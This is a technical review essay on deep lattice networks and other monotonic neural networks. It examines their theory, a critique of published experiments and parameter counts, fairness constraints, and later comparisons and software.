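With simplex interpolation, stacking lets a model represent more functions even when the inputs are separate. For example, max(x₃, (x₁ + x₂)/2) has a crease where x₃ equals the average of x₁ and x₂. Two stacked simplex lattices can represent this function, but a single one cannot because its creases lie only where two inputs are equal.

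Seungil You and colleagues also estimate that when D simplex lattices feed into another, the resulting function has on the order of (D!)! flat pieces. This is far too high if the D lattices all take the same D inputs, because they then share the same D! regions, and the top lattice can cut each region into at most D! pieces, for a total of at most (D!)². For D = 4 that is 576, while (4!)! is about 6 × 10²³.

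### Minima, maxima and universal approximation

The main theoretical result rests on an older design, the *min-max network*, which Sill introduced in *Monotonic Networks*. The network computes many linear functions with non-negative weights, sorts them into groups, takes the maximum within each group and then takes the minimum over the groups. Each step preserves monotonicity. Sill tested the network on ratings for 196 corporate bonds, using ten financial ratios. Its average squared error on held-out bonds was 3.43, compared with 3.77 for the best ordinary neural network and 4.09 for a linear model.

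Sill also proved that such networks can approximate any continuous monotonic function with bounded slopes as closely as desired. The proof uses a grid over the inputs, with one group per grid point. Each group outputs the target's value at its grid point as long as no input exceeds the corresponding coordinate of that point, and its output rises steeply once one does. The minimum over all groups then follows the target in small steps. Daniëls and Velikova (2010), in *Monotone and partially monotone neural networks*, extended Sill's results to functions that are monotonic in only some inputs.

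A simplex lattice can compute minima and maxima, so a DLN can imitate a min-max network. At the point (0.6, 0.2), the simplex weights from the first section are 0.4 on (0,0), 0.4 on (1,0) and 0.2 on (1,1). A table with 1 at the all-ones corner and 0 everywhere else gives 0.2, the minimum. For the maximum, You and colleagues print a table with 1 in the first place and 0 everywhere else. Read as corner values, this table gives 0.4, which is 1 minus the maximum, so the function falls as the inputs rise. The correct table has 0 at the origin and 1 at every other corner, which gives 0.6. The error seems to come from the proof, which multiplies the stored numbers by the sorted inputs as though they were slopes. With the corrected table, an embedding followed by two layers of simplex lattices can still approximate any continuous partially monotonic function.

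We can infer little from this about the networks in the experiments, which all used multilinear interpolation. With that interpolation, the corrected table computes x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, which is 0.68 at (0.6, 0.2). Calibrators and embeddings may make up for the difference, but the proof does not cover that case.

The construction can also be enormous. Sill's proof requires 10¹⁰ groups for ten inputs with ten grid points each. Even with 90 groups, as in You and colleagues' own min-max network for User Intent, a single lattice that takes the minimum over all of them would need 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) corner values. A lattice that takes the maximum over the groups would need just as many if the order of the two operations were reversed. With more depth, 89 two-input lattices in seven layers can find the minimum of 90 numbers with only 356 corner values, but this would not reduce the number of groups.

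### Four experiments

Seungil You and colleagues compared DLNs with Crystals and min-max networks on four tasks. On the two tasks where every input is monotonic, they also compared them with a ReLU network with non-negative weights. All the models guaranteed monotonicity, and the researchers tuned each on separate validation data.

For User Intent, the training and validation examples came from the United States and the test examples from 20 other countries. Adult is the census task from the previous section, but with a different split and with each category as a separate yes/no input. In Rater Score, the model predicts the average score that one to five people gave a search result or similar candidate. In Usefulness, the model predicts whether a candidate adds useful information to another one. The first three rows below show test accuracy, and the last shows squared error, where lower is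 better.

| Task | Test cases | DLN | Crystals | Min-max | Non-negative ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User Intent | 176,792 | 72.48% | 72.01% | 72.02% | – |
| Adult | 16,281 | 86.08% | 85.87% | 84.63% | – |
| Usefulness | 7,919 | 65.26% | 65.13% | 63.65% | 62.88% |
| Rater Score | 195,748 | 1.2096 | 1.2109 | 1.3447 | 1.3939 |

The DLN was the most accurate every time, but it beat Crystals by only 0.47 points on User Intent, 0.21 on Adult and 0.13 on Usefulness. Each accuracy has a standard error from random sampling of the test cases of about 0.11, 0.27 and 0.54 points on these tasks, respectively, so only the User Intent gain is clearly larger than the sampling error.

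A paired test would be more sensitive. Both models answered the same cases, and only the cases that exactly one of them got right help show which is better. Seungil You and colleagues don't report how many such cases there were, but the totals limit what a paired test could find. On Usefulness, the DLN got about 10 more cases right. That lead would amount to two standard errors only if exactly one model was right on at most about 25 of the 7,919 cases, which seems unlikely for two such different models. On Adult, the DLN led by 34 cases, and the corresponding limit is about 290. On User Intent, it led by about 830 cases, which exceeds two and a half standard errors however often the models differed.

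On Rater Score, the error fell by about 0.1%. The paper by You and colleagues does not report the spread of individual errors, which is needed to judge this figure. It also does not report variation between training runs, although a reviewer noted that the results were close to those of Crystals and asked whether they were stable.

The first version of the paper includes two more DLNs for User Intent, which give some indication of how stable the results are. One, with five lattices of ten inputs feeding a final lattice, scored 72.59% on the test data from abroad, the best of all the models. The other had a single ten-input lattice and scored 71.73%, below Crystals. These scores differ by 0.86 points, nearly twice the DLN's reported lead. The 72.59% model had also done worse than Crystals on the American validation data, so accuracy on that data did not reliably predict accuracy abroad. In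 the final paper, Seungil You and colleagues followed the proper procedure by keeping the DLN with the best validation score rather than the best test score.

### The weaker baselines

The DLN beat the other two kinds of network by wider margins, but both had serious limitations. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions, whose slope never decreases along a straight line. Such a network can't represent diminishing returns, where each further increase in an input adds less than the one before.

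Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025), in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, prove a stronger limit, that raising one input of such a network can never reduce the effect of another. The network therefore cannot closely approximate the maximum of two inputs, whatever its depth, because the smaller input has no effect once the other exceeds it. It also cannot represent the two-input table from the first section, where the first input adds 0.8 when the second is 0 but only 0.1 when the second is 1. Sartor and colleagues show that making the weights non-*positive* instead removes the limit for ReLU networks with at least four layers, because an even number of reversals restores the original direction.

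Min-max networks have no such theoretical limit, but they are hard to train. Only one linear function determines the output at any point, so training adjusts only the functions that are active for some example. Igel (2024), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, fitted networks with 36 linear functions to three simple curves, 21 times each. After training, an average of 2.8 functions were active on the test data, and never more than five. Replacing the minima and maxima with smooth approximations raised the average to over 31 and cut the median test error by a factor of 10 or more. These tiny problems had one input, so they don't show how many functions were idle in You and colleagues' networks, but the same mechanism applies there.

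The design is still in use. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) uses the smooth version, although the original has the advantage of a closed formula for the input at which the output reaches a given level. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, use a network of minima and maxima to certify the safety of simulated systems with up to 13,659 state variables.

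None of the four experiments includes a network without constraints, which another reviewer had suggested adding, so they cannot show whether monotonicity raised or lowered the DLN's accuracy.

### What the parameter counts reveal

Some of the published settings don't match the published parameter counts. The totals for Rater Score (81,601), Usefulness (81,051) and User Intent fit the six layers exactly. For Adult, the paper lists 70 lattices of five inputs and 40,549 parameters, but with 70 lattices the calibrators alone would have 51,000. The 70 is probably a misprint, because 30 lattices give the listed total exactly: 27,000 parameters in the calibrators, 12,558 in the embedding, 960 in the lattices and 31 in the last layer.

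The non-negative networks are more puzzling. The listed size for Usefulness is one layer of 1,000 units, which would have 11,001 parameters with nine inputs, but the table lists 2,012 parameters. If all layers are equally wide and every unit has a bias term, the only network with that count has 1,001 layers of one unit each. Either the count is wrong or this baseline was very poor.

The parameter counts for the min-max networks equal the number of linear functions times one more than the number of inputs. This leaves no parameters for calibrators, so these networks apparently used uncalibrated inputs, another disadvantage relative to the DLN.

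The parameter counts for Crystals matter most because it is the closest competitor. Seungil You and colleagues state that all calibrators in all models had 100 keypoints, but all four Crystals totals fit a model with 10 keypoints per calibrator and separate calibrators for each lattice. On User Intent, for example, 80 lattices of seven inputs have 80 × (128 + 7 × 10) = 15,840 parameters, which is the printed number. With 100 keypoints, there would be 66,240.

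If this arithmetic matches the experiments, the DLN had finer calibrators as well as more layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. Finer calibrators are not necessarily better, and many of the DLN's parameters on Adult are unnecessary because a yes/no input needs only two keypoints. Still, the calibrators could account for part of the clear gain on User Intent. Retraining Crystals with 100 keypoints on the same data would separate their effect from that of depth.

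## Objections, later comparisons and use

Canini et al. and You et al. both list interpretability among the benefits of monotonic models, and reviewers of both papers questioned this. One reviewer of the Canini paper accepted that a person might be able to read a single lattice, but found no explanation of how anyone would read hundreds of them. Lattices stacked in a deep network are even harder to read.

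### Knowing the direction of an effect

Gupta's group and the reviewers mean different things by interpretability. For Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2016), "a key interpretability issue in practice" is whether a model is guaranteed to be monotonic, whereas the reviewers wanted to follow the model's computation.

Suppose a lender's DLN turns down an applicant. If the model is monotonic in income, she knows that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, would not have lowered her score, but not whether it would have raised it or which inputs led to the refusal. Those answers depend on thousands of corner values and calibrator heights, and the guarantee constrains only the order of some of them.

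Gupta's clearest public statement on the matter is in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, written with Serena Wang, which calls monotonicity constraints "fairly easy to explain and reason about for laypeople". The claim is about the constraints rather than the trained model, and it is easy to accept. In *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice*, Narayan and Zhao give the example of a law school admissions model, whose developers can promise before training that it will never penalize higher grades or test scores.

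Plots of a finished model cannot replace a guarantee that it is monotonic. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, by Xingchao Liu and colleagues, describes a network that predicts whether people will reoffend. Around one person's record, the network's output rose with each of the four inputs that should raise it. Yet a second record scored higher than the first, even though none of those four inputs was higher and all the other inputs were the same.

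The guarantee can also make a plot more useful. The documentation of PyTorch Lattice, an open-source library, suggests charting a house-price model's calibrated value for each postcode. If all the lattices share that calibrator and are monotonic in its output, a postcode with a taller bar never gets a lower predicted price than one with a shorter bar, other things equal. This holds for any number of lattices, but the chart doesn't show how much the prices differ. If each lattice has its own calibrator, the charts may rank the postcodes differently.

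Narayan and Zhao illustrate debugging with a model of box-office takings. One block of layers processes the names of the director and actors, other blocks process the remaining inputs, and a final monotonic block combines the results. When a prediction is absurdly high, an engineer can look for the block with an unusually high output. This only locates the faulty block, so it only partly answers the reviewer who asked Seungil You and colleagues why a deep model should be easy to debug. The reviewers were right that nobody can read hundreds of lattices, and "predictable" would have been a better word for these models than "interpretable".

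### The gender wage gap as a constraint

In both papers, the models for the Adult census data constrain predicted income to increase with capital gains, weekly hours, education and "the gender wage gap". The last constraint presumably means that a man's score for earning over $50,000 can never be lower than that of a woman with otherwise identical inputs.

This constraint is a reasonable use of prior knowledge about average earnings. But it applies to every combination of inputs, including any occupation or age group in which women earn more, and no amount of data can override it there. It allows equal scores for men and women and rules out only a gap in women's favour. That may do little harm in a benchmark, but if a bank used the scores to set credit limits, no woman could get a higher limit than an otherwise identical man. Neither paper separates the effect of this constraint from that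 of the other three.

The data do not determine which features to constrain. YDF's *Monotonic*, a tutorial for a library of tree-based models, uses the same dataset and constrains only age and weekly hours. Even the age constraint is doubtful, since many people's incomes fall when they retire.

Wang and Gupta base the direction of a constraint on an ethical rule instead of a pattern in society. One rule is never to penalize a good attribute. Another is to favour the less fortunate when there is no other relevant difference, which could reverse the constraint on the Adult dataset. They tested such rules on three public datasets, using a plain sum of calibrators with no lattices.

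The first dataset covers 27,234 law students, and the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam. Among students with an admission test score of 15, an ordinary neural network rated those with a grade average of 2.7 as more likely to pass than those with 3.5. The constrained model cannot do this, and it was 94.97% accurate, compared with 94.89% for the network.

On credit-card records from Taiwan, the unconstrained model rated people five or six months behind on their bills as safer than people two or three months behind. Only 122 training examples were of people three or more months behind, so the model had probably fitted noise. With all 24 inputs, six constraints lowered test accuracy from 82.02% to 80.86%. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to the randomness of the sample, because training accuracy hardly changed. But the drop amounts to about 70 of 6,000 test cases. If both models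 were tested on the same cases, much of the random variation should cancel out, so the constraints themselves may have reduced accuracy.

The third experiment used 619,327 requests for school funding. Adding constraints that favoured poorer schools and projects that reach more pupils did not change the quality of the ranking, which stayed at 0.746 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Rules about pairs of individuals do not stop group averages from going the other way, but Wang and Gupta prove a limit on this when scores are non-negative. Suppose an admissions model never scores a richer student above a poorer one who does the same number of hours of extracurricular activities. Then

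average score of richer students ≤ C × average score of poorer students.

C is the largest ratio, across activity levels, of the share of richer students at that level to the share of poorer students. The proof first replaces every richer student with a poorer one who does the same activities, which cannot lower the average. It then changes the mix of activities to match that of the poorer students, which divides the weight of any activity level by at most C. If 40% of richer students and 20% of poorer students do ten hours a week, C is at least 2, so the bound can be loose. The converse does not hold, because two groups can have equal averages while the model treats individuals in the wrong order.

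Wang and Gupta also warn that inputs that look harmless can act as proxies for sensitive ones. On the Adult dataset, removing the wage-gap constraint, or even each person's sex, would not stop a model from learning the gap through occupation.

### Checking an ordinary network after training

Other researchers objected to the lattices themselves. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) describes them as computationally demanding in many dimensions and structurally rigid, with a "step-wise" response. The first point is true of one large lattice, but the DLNs in the 2017 experiments used lattices of at most ten inputs. "Step-wise" is wrong for multilinear interpolation, which is continuous. The paper proposes training an ordinary network with a penalty for slopes in the wrong direction, which leaves the architecture unrestricted but does not guarantee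 monotonicity.

Liu and colleagues added a check to the penalty method to guarantee monotonicity. They penalize slopes of the wrong sign at 1,024 random points in each training step and then search for the lowest slope anywhere in the input range. If that slope is negative, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again.

The search is possible because each ReLU unit is either on or off. In a two-layer network, the slope with respect to an input is the sum of fixed contributions from the units that are on. If one unit contributes 3 and another −2, the network is monotonic as long as the second unit is never on without the first. A solver that handles both yes/no and continuous variables can test this over the whole input range. The test took less than four seconds with 100 units in the first layer, but exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 units. For deeper networks, Liu and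 colleagues check two layers at a time. A network that passes every check is monotonic, but some monotonic networks fail.

On COMPAS, a dataset of arrest records from Florida, their network was 68.8% accurate, compared with 67.9% for the DLN and 66.3% for Crystals. The test set has 1,235 people, so their network made about 11 more correct predictions than the DLN, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. On loan defaults, with 70,212 test cases, the three models were within 0.2 points of one another.

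The results on the fourth dataset, of chest X-rays, favour lattices more than the headline result suggests. Liu and colleagues' network scored 66.3% against the DLN's 65.4%, but only their network could adjust the layers that process the image. With those layers frozen, as they were for the DLN, their network scored 62.3%. Liu and colleagues write that DLNs cannot train together with an image network, but Erdmann and colleagues later trained a DLN jointly with another kind of network, using the usual gradient method.

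These experiments also include a monotonic version of XGBoost, which provides the comparison with boosted trees that a reviewer had wanted in 2016. XGBoost beat both lattice models on COMPAS, with 68.5%, and lost to both on the other three datasets.

The parameter counts for the lattice models look unreliable. For Blog Feedback, which has 276 inputs, Liu and colleagues list 15,840 parameters for Crystals and 27,903 for the DLN. Seungil You and colleagues report the same two numbers for their User Intent task, which has 49 inputs. With 100 keypoints per calibrator, the first layer of a DLN on Blog Feedback would need 27,600 parameters, leaving 303 for the rest of the network. The counts for the min-max networks do fit the new datasets, so the lattice counts were probably copied by mistake. That would not make the accuracies wrong, but it weakens the claim that certified networks are smaller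 and raises doubts about how carefully the lattice models were tuned.

### Guarantees without lattices or checks

Sartor and colleagues build the guarantee into an ordinary-looking layer:

output = W⁺·σ(x) + W⁻·σ(−x) + b.

Here σ is an increasing function such as ReLU, W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. When x rises, σ(x) cannot fall and σ(−x) cannot rise. Multiplying σ(−x) by a negative weight reverses its direction, so both terms are non-decreasing whatever weights training produces, and training doesn't need to enforce inequalities or use projections. Inputs that need no constraint can first go through an ordinary network.

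With ReLU, a positive weight gives a curve that is flat and then rises, while a negative weight gives one that rises and then goes flat. A network with both shapes can represent diminishing returns, which a network using only ReLU and non-negative weights cannot.

Sartor and colleagues prove that four layers can fit any finite set of points from a monotonic function. Two opposite ReLU shapes in succession can approximate a sudden step. A point with a higher target than another must also be higher in at least one input, so a step in the first layer can separate the two. The next two layers combine these steps into one region for each point, containing exactly the points whose targets are at least as high as its own. The last layer adds the increase in the target from each region to the next. This construction takes roughly one first-layer unit for every pair of points, or about 500,000 for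 1,000 points, so the proof is of little help in judging networks of practical size.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks resemble DLNs more closely. They put a separate trained curve on every connection and add up the results at each unit, much as a DLN adds up calibrated inputs. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) use smooth curves that increase whenever their coefficients are in increasing order. They compute each coefficient by adding the exponential of an unconstrained number to the previous coefficient. Exponentials are always positive, so the coefficients stay in order, whereas a DLN has to restore the order by projection.

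The table combines the published scores. It shows root-mean-square error for Blog Feedback and mean squared error for Auto MPG, a dataset on cars' fuel consumption. Lower is better for both.

| Model | COMPAS | Blog Feedback | Loan defaults | Auto MPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crystals | 66.3% | 0.164 | 65.0% | – |
| DLN | 67.9% | 0.161 | 65.1% | 13.34 |
| Monotonic XGBoost | 68.5% | 0.176 | 63.7% | – |
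| Liu and colleagues | 68.8% | 0.158 | 65.2% | – |
| Non-negative weights, S-shaped units | 69.3% | 0.154 | 65.2% | 10.31 |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 0.149 | 65.4% | 7.34 |
| Krasnov and colleagues | 69.6% | 0.154 | 65.5% | 6.7 |

The lattice models do badly here. Even a basic network with non-negative weights beats the DLN in every column if it uses S-shaped units instead of ReLU. On Auto MPG, the typical error falls from about 3.7 miles per gallon for the DLN to 2.7 for Sartor and colleagues' network. The differences on COMPAS are much less impressive, because the top two models are about one person apart. The 6.7 score on Auto MPG has a spread of 4.2, and an earlier monotonic Kolmogorov–Arnold network scored 6.2.

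The DLN's scores on the first three datasets match those of Liu and colleagues, including the margins of error, so they were evidently copied. Sartor and colleagues took their code and datasets largely from a 2023 paper by Runje and Shankaranarayana, and the DLN's Auto MPG score may have come from there or from an older comparison. Much of the later evidence against lattices therefore comes from one group's 2020 training runs, whose parameter counts look wrong.

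Krasnov and colleagues also compared their model with an unconstrained version of itself, a test missing from the 2017 DLN experiments. On simple increasing functions of four inputs, the median squared error was 0.01 with the constraints and 105.12 without them. An error that large suggests the unconstrained network failed altogether, so the result is weak evidence about how much monotonicity helps a model that already works. A newer lattice design had an error of 0.03 on the same task.

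Krasnov and colleagues say that being able to see the curve on each connection makes the model easier to interpret. The 2016 reviewer's question applies here too, because someone who can plot every curve still has to work out what hundreds of them do together.

### Software and forecasting

Google released its lattice models as an open-source library, TensorFlow Lattice. It supports several rules besides monotonicity. Narayan and Zhao give the example of a model that recommends coffee shops and should rely more on an average rating when there is good reason to trust it. With two inputs, rating and confidence, the rule puts the four corner values in this order, from highest to lowest:

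1. High rating, high confidence
2. High rating, low confidence
3. Low rating, low confidence
4. Low rating, high confidence

More confidence in a shop's rating raises the shop's score if the rating is good and lowers it if the rating is bad. Requiring the score always to rise with confidence would rule this out, but a lattice can enforce this pattern with only a few comparisons between its corners. Narayan and Zhao advise caution with such rules in deep models, because their combined effect across layers is hard to work out.

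Forecasting whole probability distributions is a good use of the basic guarantee. Narayan and colleagues had done this with the TensorFlow library, making the desired probability a monotonic input. Erdmann and colleagues used the same idea in PyTorch Lattice to forecast sunlight at a Norwegian weather station. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, reads four days of measurements and condenses them into 128 numbers. The DLN combines these with the desired probability to forecast the next 36 hours. Every small lattice receives the probability as one of its inputs.

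Training draws a new probability at random for each batch. When that probability is 90%, training penalizes a forecast that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the forecast up until the true value falls below it 90% of the time.

The DLN's mean absolute error was 43.3, compared with 42.6 for an unconstrained network, a difference within the variation between training runs. The unconstrained network put 3.075% of its forecasts for different probabilities in the wrong order, which cannot happen with the DLN. The scalable monotonic neural network, a newer monotonic design, had an error of 47.5. It had beaten DLNs in earlier comparisons on other tasks, so the ranking of monotonic models depends on the problem and perhaps on who tunes them.

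One score in this study looks unreliable. It is the training loss averaged over eleven probabilities, where lower is better, and the DLN scored 29.2 while the unconstrained network scored 27.7. By the published formula, if the DLN gave its median forecast for every probability, it would score half its mean absolute error, or 21.6. Sensible forecasts for the other probabilities should lower that figure. The DLN's ranges contained the true value about as often as they should, so the problem is more likely to be in the calculation than in the forecasts.

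To provide the guarantee, the DLN used more than twice as many parameters as the scalable network and took over two seconds per forecast on a laptop. When the list of probabilities is fixed, the forecasts can instead be sorted into the right order afterwards, which takes much less computation. Erdmann and colleagues object that sorting discards the relations the model has learned, but they also cite reports that it can improve accuracy. A DLN has a clearer advantage when users may ask for any probability, or when the output must also be monotonic in other inputs.
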